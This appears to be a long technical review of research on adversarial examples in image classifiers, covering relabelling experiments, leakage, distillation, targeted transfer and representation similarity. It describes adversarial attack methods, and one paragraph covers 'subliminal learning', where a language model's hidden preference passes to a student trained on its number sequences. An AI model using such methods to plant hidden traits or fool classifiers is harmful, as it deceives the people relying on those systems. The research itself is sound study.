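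Goh describes the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% appears to be the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy for the random-target set was 63.3%, so 23.5% is about 37% of the original accuracy instead of 27%. (Goh's 44% for the shifted-target set does match CIFAR-10.) Neither ratio measures the share of the accuracy due to leakage, because a classifier that had learned nothing would get 10% by chance, and two classifiers can get the same picture right by using different features. Goh's test shows that the random-target set contains learnable robust cues, but not how far the original deep network relied on them.

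Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound on leakage, because a deep network could extract robust features that a linear model can't. The robust-source control, in which PGD had to work mainly through robust features, gives a rough estimate of how much a deep network could learn from them. A new deep network trained on that control's random-target set ended at 25.2% accuracy. With a standard source model, only part of each perturbation involves robust features, so leakage would probably produce no more accuracy than that. The estimate is loose, because the new network had been more accurate earlier in training, but it suggests that most of the 63.3% comes from something other than leakage.

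Goh certified the features as robust to changes of up to 0.25, but the relabelled images contain changes of up to 0.5, and a feature that is robust at the smaller limit might not be at the larger one. The shifted-target result makes this less of a concern, because if the attack had reversed these features, they would have pointed towards the new labels and the linear classifier should have scored above 10%.

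### Why the shifted-target set withstands the objection

In the shifted-target set, robust features lower the new network's accuracy because the visible content of the training images points to the wrong class. Goh found "negative leakage" there, since robust features alone gave 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance. The deep network still reached 43.7%, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy.

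The protection is less complete with ten classes than in the cat and dog example. Each class is relabelled as the next one in CIFAR-10's fixed order, and for eight of the ten, the next class is of the same general kind, such as birds becoming cats or ships becoming trucks. Only automobiles, which become birds, and horses, which become ships, cross between vehicles and animals. A network could therefore learn from visible content that animals get animal labels, which is also true of ordinary pictures. But a classifier that could only tell the six animals from the four vehicles, and guessed within each group, would be right 20% of the time, which is less than half of 43.7%.

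Kumano and colleagues ran both versions of the experiment on three datasets. They drew random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so no frog picture was labelled "frog", which makes leakage slightly harder. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Dataset | L2, random targets | L2, shifted targets | L-infinity, random targets | L-infinity, shifted targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
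| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% |

The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 used the same limit, number of steps and step length as the original. With a WideResNet, it gave almost the same shifted-target accuracy, 42.8% against 43.7%. The gap between random-target and shifted-target accuracy doesn't measure leakage, because visible content is nearly neutral in the random-target set but misleading in the shifted-target set. Five of the six shifted-target results are well above chance. The exception is the L-infinity attack on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 89.1% with random targets to chance with shifted ones. For that attack, the shifted-target result provides no evidence against leakage, and robust features could account for much of the 89.1%.

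Kumano and colleagues' test with noise images doesn't exclude the kind of leakage Goh measured, because PGD can still add a small amount of a robust feature to noise. Accuracy on real test images was also modest, between 26% and 33% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was about 10%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that noise may be too different from natural CIFAR-10 images for a network to learn features that carry over.

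### Learning from another network's mistakes

Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Wallace argued that training on the relabelled images is an indirect form of distillation, and showed that a network can learn from falsely labelled images that contain no perturbations.

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then replaced the labels of all 50,000 training pictures with this network's predictions and threw away every picture it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels. He trained a new ResNet-18 on them for 50 passes, starting from fresh random weights, and it classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

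This works because a network's mistakes aren't random. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that picture and label can learn the same association, which also helps it recognize real frogs. A green background is visible to people and may well be robust, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that a network has learned non-robust features.

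In a second experiment, Wallace trained a small convolutional network to recognise MNIST digits, with 99.1% accuracy, and ran it on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Its labels make no sense to a person; a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these clothing pictures and digit labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly. Rescaling the clothing pictures to the average brightness and contrast of MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

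Wallace's third example has no useful features. He placed 32 random points in a square, randomly assigned each to one of two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's prediction, and trained a second network on the moved points with their new, wrong labels. The second network gave 23 of the original 32 points their original labels. Random guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Since the original labels were random, the second network must have recovered part of the first network's decision boundary.

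### How far does the reply answer Wallace?

Engstrom and colleagues reply that their result holds across different architectures, so the new network must be copying the source model's features, as they had proposed, and not its weights. They repeat their World 1 argument that copying only useless features wouldn't help the network classify ordinary pictures. They add that ordinary training is also a kind of feature distillation, from the people who labelled the dataset to the network.

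The point about architectures is a weaker argument against distillation than it seems. Distillation usually means copying outputs, and engineers routinely use it to train a small network from a larger one with different weights. Wallace didn't claim that the weights were copied either, and wrote of recovering the original model's features. The two sides disagree more about whether to call this distillation than about what happens.

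The point about ordinary pictures is much stronger. Wallace tested the 32-point example on the same points the first network had memorised, so a copied rule could score well even if it was useless. The CIFAR-10 test pictures are new to both networks, so a copied rule must be useful to score well on them.

Engstrom and colleagues also dispute that labels consistent with a source model are enough to reproduce it. A linear classifier has so few parameters that its outputs on a modest number of points can determine it, but a large network can fit any labelling of 50,000 images, so it can agree with the source model on all of them and still behave differently elsewhere. They cite Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Nakkiran's non-transferring set is a direct counterexample, because its labels also match the source model's predictions, yet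 a new network trained on it learns almost nothing about the true classes.

The reply leaves a gap because the broad definition counts any function of the picture as a feature, so showing that distillation works through useful features doesn't show that they are non-robust. The evidence that they are non-robust comes from the design of the shifted-target set. In Wallace's experiment, the source model chose the labels, and a visible cue such as a green background could link a picture to its label. In the shifted-target set, a fixed rule determines the labels, so they contain no information about the source model. The new network can learn about that model only from the perturbations, and visible cues lead it to the wrong class.

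Distillation also can't explain targeted transfer, because the receiving model trains on ordinary images with human labels and never on the source model's outputs.

### How one perturbation can contain a training set

The theory developed by Kumano and colleagues explains how perturbations can transmit so much of what a network has learned. The simplified version of their first proof gave every training picture the same weight. In the full version, which uses a theorem by Frei and colleagues, the source model's answer for any picture z after unlimited training is the sign of

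s(z) = Σ λₖ yₖ ⟨xₖ, z⟩

where xₖ is a training picture, yₖ is its label (+1 or −1) and every weight λₖ is positive. The perturbation moves a picture along the direction in which this score rises fastest, q = Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ, or directly against it, depending on the target. Each perturbation therefore contains every training picture, and because the pictures are nearly at right angles, they don't cancel each other out. Multiplying q by a single training picture xⱼ gives approximately

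⟨q, xⱼ⟩ ≈ λⱼ yⱼ ‖xⱼ‖²

and the sign of the result is that picture's label. In this idealised case, someone who had one perturbation and knew its target could recover the label of any training picture they tried.

A network can learn another network's random labels from its perturbations, as Kumano and colleagues showed with artificial data. They generated 1,000 images of pure noise, each with 10,000 values, and gave them random labels. They trained a network on these images and used it to perturb 10,000 fresh noise images towards random targets. The perturbations had a length of at most 0.78, while the noise images have a typical length of about 58. A second network, trained only on the perturbed images and their targets, gave 99% of the original images their random labels. With 100 perturbed images instead of 10,000, the figure was 65%, and without perturbations it was about 50%.

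The labels in that experiment were effectively random, so no pattern in them could help classify new images. The perturbations had passed on what the first network memorised. Kumano and colleagues present their theory as support for the feature hypothesis, but it supports Wallace's description equally well, because the mathematics is the same whether the source model has learned something useful or memorised random labels. Only a test on new images, as on CIFAR-10, can distinguish the two cases.

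The assumptions of the first paper rule out real photographs. In a space of 3,072 pixel values, at most 3,072 pictures can be exactly at right angles to one another, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The theorem allows small deviations from right angles, but the allowed deviation shrinks as the training set grows, and so does the largest allowed perturbation. The attack is also idealised, because it targets the linear rule s(z) instead of the network itself.

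The sequel by Kumano and colleagues removes most of these restrictions, including those on perturbation size and length of training. The perturbation of picture xₙ then points along

(1/N) Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder

for the simplest loss function, up to a scaling factor and the sign of the target. The number Φ is positive and larger for training pictures that resemble xₙ, so each perturbation draws most heavily on similar pictures. The remainder matters less with longer training and more pixel values.

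Without the right-angle assumption, the training pictures can partly cancel one another. A perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, so it can't keep 50,000 separate pictures and their labels readable. Details that appear in only a few pictures should tend to average out, while patterns common to most pictures of a class add up. This would favour useful features over memorised ones, although the theorem doesn't establish which survive.

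In exchange, the sequel requires a hidden layer so wide that the weights hardly move during training. For CIFAR-10, that means over nine million hidden units, before multiplying by any constant factors. Kumano and colleagues found that about 100 units were enough on artificial data with up to 100 dimensions. Their theory still covers only two-layer networks, in which the perturbations are made of raw training images. They acknowledge that deep networks usually learn more abstract features, which the theory doesn't describe.

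Neither paper resolves the question of leakage. A weighted sum of training images includes their visible shapes as well as their faint patterns, and the first paper explicitly leaves aside whether the features in a perturbation are robust. For reversed labels, it also assumes that standard classifiers use only non-robust features, which is close to what the shifted-target experiment was meant to show.

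### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

In subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, what one network can teach another depends much more on how closely the two are related than it does with relabelled adversarial examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a language model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers sometimes also comes to favour cats. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and their theory relies on a shared start. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the same requirement for images, where a student learns to classify MNIST digits by matching a teacher's untrained extra outputs on random noise. Later results for language models are mixed. *Subliminal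 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports none for letter counting between different base models, with 9.5% accuracy against 9.3% for a control. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary, though it makes a large difference. Among Pythia students that exceeded every control, the median rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when both starting weights and data order differed. Relabelled adversarial examples teach networks with fresh random weights and different architectures far more reliably,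 and the sequel by Kumano and colleagues likewise assumes independent starting weights. A likely reason is that the new image network trains and is tested on the same class names, so it can connect a perturbation towards "frog" directly with real frogs, whereas a list of numbers has no obvious connection with cats. This contrast with subliminal learning favours the view that the useful signal is in the perturbed pictures and doesn't depend on a match between two networks' weights.

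## Why is targeted transfer weak between ordinary networks if they share features?

Targeted transfer between ordinary networks is often weak because common attacks miss some of the features both networks use, and because the networks may share only a small part of their features. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 source models to perturb 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested the pictures on twelve receiving models. By chance, a receiving model would choose the target class for about one picture in 1,000.

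Targeted transfer between ordinary networks is sometimes strong. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran plain PGD on ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Between 53.5% and 85.4% of the images reached their target class in networks of four other designs. On ImageNette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes, the rate from an ordinary ResNet-50 was 60.3% for DenseNet-121 and 19.5% for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. With all 1,000 classes and the standard loss, Springer and colleagues measured 40.5% and 6.4% for the same designs. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the larger number of classes probably explains part of the gap.

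### The same networks under different attacks

Springer and colleagues ran each attack for 300 steps and limited the perturbation to 16/255. At each step they randomly resized, cropped and flipped the picture before computing the gradient, then smoothed the gradient and combined it with those of earlier steps. This makes it harder for a perturbation to depend on the exact position of each pixel. They kept this procedure the same while comparing several losses.

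Cross-entropy, the usual loss, hardly changes once the source model is confident in the target class. The logit loss uses only the target's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. That score has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising it for all 300 steps.

The table gives targeted transfer rates from ResNet-50. The number after "robust" is the L2 limit used in the source model's adversarial training. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with short descriptions.

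| Receiving model | Ordinary source, cross-entropy | Ordinary source, logit | Robust 0.1, cross-entropy | Robust 0.1, logit | Robust 1, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 40.5% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 10.4% | 45.9% | 54.0% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 9.6% | 40.0% | 59.4% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 4.6% | 15.3% | 45.8% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 0.8% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
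| CLIP | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

With an ordinary source, changing the loss raised the targeted transfer rate for Xception from 10.4% to 45.9%. Neither network changed, so they shared the same features both times. A low rate may therefore mean only that the attack made poor use of the features two networks share, so it doesn't measure how little they share.

Later attacks have changed the rates by similar amounts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that adding a fine-tuning stage to a cross-entropy attack raised the rate from an ordinary DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked 500 pictures on an ordinary ResNet-50 with ten rounds of plain PGD. The attack reached the target for 99.4% of them on ResNet-50, but for none on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, or on the transformers ViT and Swin. Chance alone would produce an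 average of about 0.5 successes in 500. The best of the other attacks they tried, which transforms the input while computing gradients, succeeded for 20.2% of pictures on ConvNeXt, 10.6% on ViT and 4.4% on Swin. The zeros from plain PGD therefore don't show that these networks share nothing with ResNet-50. At a limit of 4/255, though, even the best attack averaged 0.3%.

Targeted transfer to CLIP is harder, and the logit loss succeeded on only four of 1,000 images. These results alone don't show whether an ordinary ResNet-50 shares almost nothing with CLIP or shares features that neither loss exploits.

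### Slightly robust source models

The largest gains came from changing the source model to a slightly robust network, which is one adversarially trained against only very small perturbations. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an L2 limit of 0.1 allows an average change of less than a tenth of one step out of 255 in each colour value. The transfer attack could change every value by 16 steps.

This small amount of robustness in the source raised the logit-loss rates on the same ordinary networks from 45.9% to 77.2% for Xception, from 3.9% to 33.4% for ViT and from 0.4% to 11.2% for CLIP. Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, even though ordinary networks' features may overlap little with one another.

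*Everywhere Attack* (2025) also reports much stronger targeted transfer from slightly robust source networks, trained with an L2 limit of only 0.01. With the logit attack, Swin classified 13.1% of the images made using a ResNet-18 as the target class, and 23.2% of those made using a ResNet-50. An attack designed to improve targeted transfer raised these rates to 25.7% and 41.6%.

Making the source network more robust improves transfer only up to a point. Transfer to convolutional networks was best when the source was trained with a limit of about 0.1. The best limit was higher for transformers, and CLIP's transfer rate rose to 26.7% with a source trained with a limit of 1. Transfer rates fell above these limits.

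### Why very robust source models do worse

Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use. An attack on the robust network doesn't need to change those features, which leaves an ordinary receiving model with more evidence for the original class. This explanation fits the results for receiving models adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 3. Examples from ordinary sources did not transfer to these models, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust.

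Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. With untargeted PGD limited to 4/255, examples from the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and examples from the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The second figure is low partly because the attack fooled the robust network itself only 32.2% of the time. The difficulty of fooling very robust source networks could also reduce targeted transfer from them, regardless of which features they share with the receiving model.

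Studies disagree about whether strongly robust sources improve transfer to ordinary models. In *RobustBlack* (2024), robust sources lowered the success rate against an ordinary model but raised it against robust ones, in one case from 0.53% to 8.16%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained sources reduced accuracy more on all receiving models. That experiment counted any wrong answer as a success and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that perturbations of this size can cause errors by degrading the picture. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no consistent correlation between robustness and transfer across 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. A correlation coefficient is a poor test here, because it can be near zero when transfer first rises and then falls with robustness.

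Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the rise and fall without assuming that slightly robust networks share more features with others. They measured how sharply the source model's loss curves around ordinary pictures. They also measured gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the source model F and the receiving model G:

similarity = ⟨∇L_F, ∇L_G⟩ / (‖∇L_F‖ · ‖∇L_G‖)

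If the loss curves sharply, the gradient changes direction over short distances, and the attack follows irregularities that another network is unlikely to have. Adversarial training with a small limit on perturbation size made the loss much smoother, while gradient similarity fell slowly. Larger limits smoothed the loss only a little more, but similarity kept falling. Transfer should therefore rise at first and then fall as the limit grows.

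Their comparison with sharpness-aware minimisation, which smooths the loss without training on adversarial examples, supports part of this account. With targeted PGD at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the transfer rate to a ResNet-50 was 55.7% from an ordinary source, 77.4% from an adversarially trained one and 92.3% from one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. Better transfer evidently doesn't require adversarial training. But adversarial training did better on ImageNette, where the rate to MobileNetV2 rose from 19.5% to 52.4% with sharpness-aware minimisation and to 88.3% with adversarial training.

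Springer and colleagues would expect a slightly robust source to respond more like the receiving models, so the fall in gradient similarity is some evidence against their explanation. It isn't decisive, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared gradients for the true class on unperturbed pictures, while a targeted attack takes hundreds of steps towards another class. The two explanations are also compatible, because if smoothing removes irregularities specific to one network, the attack has to rely more on patterns that several networks use.

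### Does the whole hidden pattern transfer?

A receiving model might predict the target class because a perturbation changed many of its features, or because it changed a few that strongly affect the prediction. To find out which, Springer and colleagues measured representation transfer, which is how closely a perturbation's effect on the receiving model's last hidden layer matches its effect on the source model's.

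They chose ten target pictures and 990 starting pictures, all from different classes. For a target picture a and a starting picture b, they looked for a perturbation δ, again with a limit of 16/255, that minimised

‖h(a) − h(b + δ)‖

where h is the list of values in the source model's last hidden layer. To the source model, the altered picture then looks much like a. They gave a and b + δ to a receiving model and calculated the cosine similarity of its two lists of hidden values, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The test doesn't require the two networks to store a feature in the same place, because it compares two pictures inside one network.

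In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), perturbations of input images transferred between classifiers, but perturbations applied directly to hidden values showed little or no transfer. Two networks can respond to the same pattern in an image but represent it with different combinations of hidden values.

The table gives the average over all 9,900 pairs.

| Receiving model | Ordinary source | Robust 0.1 | Robust 1 | Robust 5 |
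|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

These numbers need a baseline from unrelated, unperturbed pictures, which Springer and colleagues don't give. Many convolutional networks have no negative values in the last hidden layer, so even unrelated pictures have a positive cosine similarity. If the values for two pictures were independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their similarity would be about

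μ² / (μ² + σ²)

which is 0.5 when the mean equals the standard deviation. If the values were centred on zero, it would be about 0. We therefore can't infer from 0.462 and 0.066 that an ordinary ResNet-50 shares seven times as much with Xception as with ViT. CLIP shows the problem clearly, because its similarity is 0.529 with an ordinary source although at most 0.4% of targeted examples transfer to it.

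Comparisons along a row are safer because the receiving model and the original pictures stay the same. With a slightly robust source, similarity rose by 0.132 for Xception and 0.129 for ViT. The lowest value in a row is also a rough upper limit for the missing baseline, if no perturbation pushed the pictures further apart. For Xception that limit is 0.404, so the ordinary source probably transmitted something. For CLIP the ordinary source gave the lowest value, so there is no evidence that it transmitted anything.

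Springer and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps that place pictures close together when a receiving model gives them similar hidden values. The altered pictures clustered around their target pictures when the source model was slightly robust, but mostly didn't when it was ordinary, although DenseNet-121 was a partial exception. High similarity between all pictures wouldn't create separate clusters, so the maps support the main result despite the missing baseline.

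The same tests on CIFAR-10 gave smaller differences. Similarity for Xception rose from 0.609 with an ordinary source to 0.667 with a source trained at 0.05, and for ViT from 0.269 to 0.370.

### How much do ordinary networks share?

Springer and colleagues think transfer from ordinary source networks may come from "the overlap of only a few highly vulnerable features". A few shared features would be enough for a targeted attack to succeed if they strongly affected the target class's score in both networks. If so, targeted transfer is still evidence of shared features, but it doesn't show that the networks use broadly the same information.

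However, the representation test can't establish that the overlap is small. The attack only has to match the source model's hidden values, and it may do so using patterns that only this network responds to, even if changing shared features would also have worked. Nakkiran's attack showed that a search can find perturbations that fool one network but barely transfer to others. An ordinary source model may be vulnerable to many perturbations of this kind.

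An earlier experiment suggests that ordinary networks can share many features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used Ilyas and colleagues' method to alter CIFAR-10 test pictures so that each one's hidden values in an ordinary ResNet-50 matched those of another picture, with no limit on the size of the change. A separately trained ResNet-50 gave 58.3% of the altered pictures the label of the picture they matched, compared with 94.1% accuracy on ordinary test pictures and 10% for guessing. When Springer and colleagues instead matched hidden values in a slightly robust network, trained with an L2 limit of 1/16, the figure rose to 79.9%. With a network trained at a limit of 1, it fell to 56.3%.

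So a slightly robust network's features were more widely usable, but an ordinary network still shared a substantial part of its features with another. The two networks had the same design and training data, which probably increased the overlap. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested whether images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. On CIFAR-10, they found close agreement between ordinary ResNets of different depths. Adversarial training also produced close agreement between ResNets and VGG networks.

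### Small details of larger patterns

The earlier paper by Springer and colleagues also proposes a reason why ordinary networks might use different features even though all the features predict the class. A non-robust feature may respond to a small detail of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call such a feature entangled with the robust feature that responds to the whole pattern. A non-robust feature may instead respond to a faint regularity in the data that is unrelated to anything visible.

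A made-up example shows how entanglement could weaken transfer. Suppose a dog's head contains 20 small details, each in different pixels, and every ordinary network uses five chosen at random. An attack on one network changes the five details it uses. On average, only 1.25 of these are among the five that a second network uses, and in about one pair of networks out of five, none are. A slightly robust network can't depend on a few details that are easy to reverse, so suppose it uses all 20. An attack on it changes all 20, including whichever five the receiving network uses. It can still change each pixel by the same amount, because an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. A very robust network might ignore the small details and respond only to the outline of the head, in which case attacks on it would transfer less.

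Springer and colleagues needed two things to test for entanglement: networks that had learned only non-robust features, and test pictures in which only robust features were useful. They trained networks on random-target and shifted-target sets, and made the test pictures by matching the hidden values of robust networks. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the network trained on the random-target set should do no better than guessing, and the one trained on the shifted-target set should do worse than guessing.

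| Training set | Ordinary test pictures | Matched to robust 1/16 | Matched to robust 1/2 | Matched to robust 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, shifted targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The shifted-target results are better evidence than the random-target results, which may include leaked robust features. On CIFAR-10, the shifted-target results are only one to four percentage points above guessing, although visible content should have pushed them below it. On ImageNet-9, a version of Restricted ImageNet with smaller pictures, they are about twice the guessing rate of roughly 11%, but that rate assumes classes of equal size.

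Because robustness depends on the chosen limit, pictures matched to the least robust network could still contain features that count as non-robust under a larger limit. The results at 1/2 and 1 mostly avoid this problem and are still better than guessing, so some entanglement seems likely. The test doesn't show that most non-robust features are entangled, or that ordinary networks use different details of the same pattern.

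### Similarity between architectures

If ordinary networks use different details of common patterns, the usual similarity measures could overestimate how much they share. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that uses their tails. Most cat pictures contain both, so the networks respond to many of the same pictures even though they use different features.

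The standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has this weakness. It takes the hidden values of two networks on the same pictures, arranged in matrices R and R′ with one row per picture and each column shifted to average zero, and calculates

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / ( ‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and it is high when the networks' hidden values rise and fall together.

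In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) separated such features by altering pictures so that their hidden values in one network matched those of other pictures. If that network uses only tails, a picture of a toucan can match a picture of a cat by gaining a tail but no ears. A network that detects ears will not respond to the change. Across nine ImageNet architectures, average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower on the altered ones.

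Similarity on the altered pictures rose as the networks became more robust. Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap is asymmetric, in that one robust network's features overlap with those of ordinary networks of many designs. We would expect this if a robust network responds to whole patterns and each ordinary network responds to some of their details. That difference would also explain why one slightly robust ResNet-50 can be a good source for so many receiving models.

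Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with three further measures and two more datasets. Similarity rose with robustness on altered pictures from all the datasets. On ordinary pictures, it rose clearly for ImageNet, but most measures showed no significant trend for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet.

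They also found that more robust networks agreed less often on the class of an ordinary picture, even on ImageNet, where their hidden values had become more alike. The difference seems to arise in the final layer, which converts hidden values into class scores. When Klabunde and colleagues trained a new final layer for very robust networks, the networks agreed more than ordinary networks do, although their accuracy fell. A perturbation could therefore affect the hidden layers of two networks in much the same way but produce the target class in only one.

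## Do the shared features belong to the data or to the way networks learn?

The evidence points to both. Ordinary photographs seem to contain many faint patterns that predict the class, and a network's training method strongly influences which of them it uses. For example, networks trained without class labels make much less use of the patterns that a classifier trained with labels picks up. A rival explanation of transfer is that both networks store unrelated features in the same overlapping way, so the pattern that fools them need not predict anything. Experiments support this mechanism in small artificial tasks, but no one knows how much of the transfer between ordinary image classifiers it explains.

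### A definition that every dataset satisfies

If useful non-robust features belong to the data, we should be able to define them without referring to any network. Nakkiran argues that the 2019 definition doesn't do this. He calls it vacuous because, by that definition, every dataset has non-robust features and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

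We can easily construct a non-robust counterpart f′ for any robust feature f. Image files store colour values as whole numbers, so we can define f′ to equal f when every value is whole and −f when any value is not. On ordinary pictures, f′ predicts the class exactly as well as f does. But an attacker can reverse it by changing one colour value by 0.5, so f′ is a useful non-robust feature.

The definition counts functions whether or not any network uses them, including f′, which no ordinary network would learn. The presence of useful non-robust features in a dataset therefore does not help explain why networks are fragile. Nakkiran wanted an "intrinsic" definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data and not on a family of classifiers or a particular training sample, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

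The objection doesn't affect the relabelling experiments, because they test patterns that real networks found and other networks then learned. But it does affect the wording of the conclusion, since "the data contain useful non-robust features" is trivially true under the 2019 definition. It is not trivial to say that the data contain faint predictive patterns that standard training picks up, and that claim refers to the way networks learn.

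### Goh's mixed feature

Goh looked for useful non-robust features among the simplest candidates, weighted sums of pixel values. Take pixel values with an average of zero, weights a, and let s be the standard deviation of ⟨a, x⟩ over the pictures. For the rescaled feature f(x) = ⟨a, x⟩ / s, the worst-case formula for linear features under an L2 limit of ε becomes

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖ / s

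The last term is how many standard deviations an attacker can shift the feature. A feature is fragile if its weights are large compared with how much it varies across real pictures.

Goh applied the formula to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions along which the pictures vary. The directions with fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. Goh found useful, non-robust features only by combining directions, and there were two ways to do this.

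One approach was to add up many fragile directions, each with its sign chosen to agree with the label. The sum predicts the class even though each direction is nearly useless alone. Goh considers this the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other was to add a robust useful feature r to a fragile feature n that has no correlation with the label. Suppose r has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can hardly move it, while n is independent of r and the attacker can shift it by 3 standard deviations. An equal mix, divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1, is

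f = (r + n) / √2

The mix has a usefulness of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, on ordinary pictures, which falls to (0.8 − 3)/√2, or about −1.56, under attack. It therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though its predictive part is robust and the part that the attacker changes doesn't help predict the class.

The shifted-target result shows that such mixtures cannot be the full explanation, and Goh agrees, as do Engstrom and colleagues. In a two-class version of that experiment, the attack moves n by 3 towards the new label, but r still has a correlation of −0.8 with that label, so a new network would learn to use r in reverse and do worse than guessing.

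This argument assumes that the new network can weigh r and n separately. If its design or training tied them together, it could use only their sum, f. In the relabelled pictures, f has an average product of 1.56 with the new labels, so the network would learn to rely on it. On ordinary pictures, f still has a usefulness of 0.57, and the network would classify most of them correctly. The experiment would succeed even though the fragile part carried no information about the class.

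The architecture alone doesn't force such a tie, since a network of the same design relies much less on fragile patterns after adversarial training. Ordinary training might still favour the sum. The shifted-target result is therefore strong evidence against mixtures that a network can separate, but weaker evidence against those it tends to learn as a single feature.

### Training without class labels

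One way to find out whether a pattern depends on the training method is to change the method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that use no class labels:

- Contrastive learning makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture, and trains a network to give them similar hidden values and to give other pictures different ones.
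- Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to remove it.

They built the training images with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, changing randomly chosen images to match the hidden values of other images in a supervised network. For the non-robust set, they used an ordinary network and kept the changes within an L2 limit of 0.5. For the robust set, they used an adversarially trained network and set no limit, so the changes were plainly visible.

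They then trained a network on each set with each method. To turn the label-free networks into classifiers, they added one linear layer and trained it on the same altered pictures and labels. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on ordinary test pictures, divided by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on ordinary pictures. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

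| Training pictures | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
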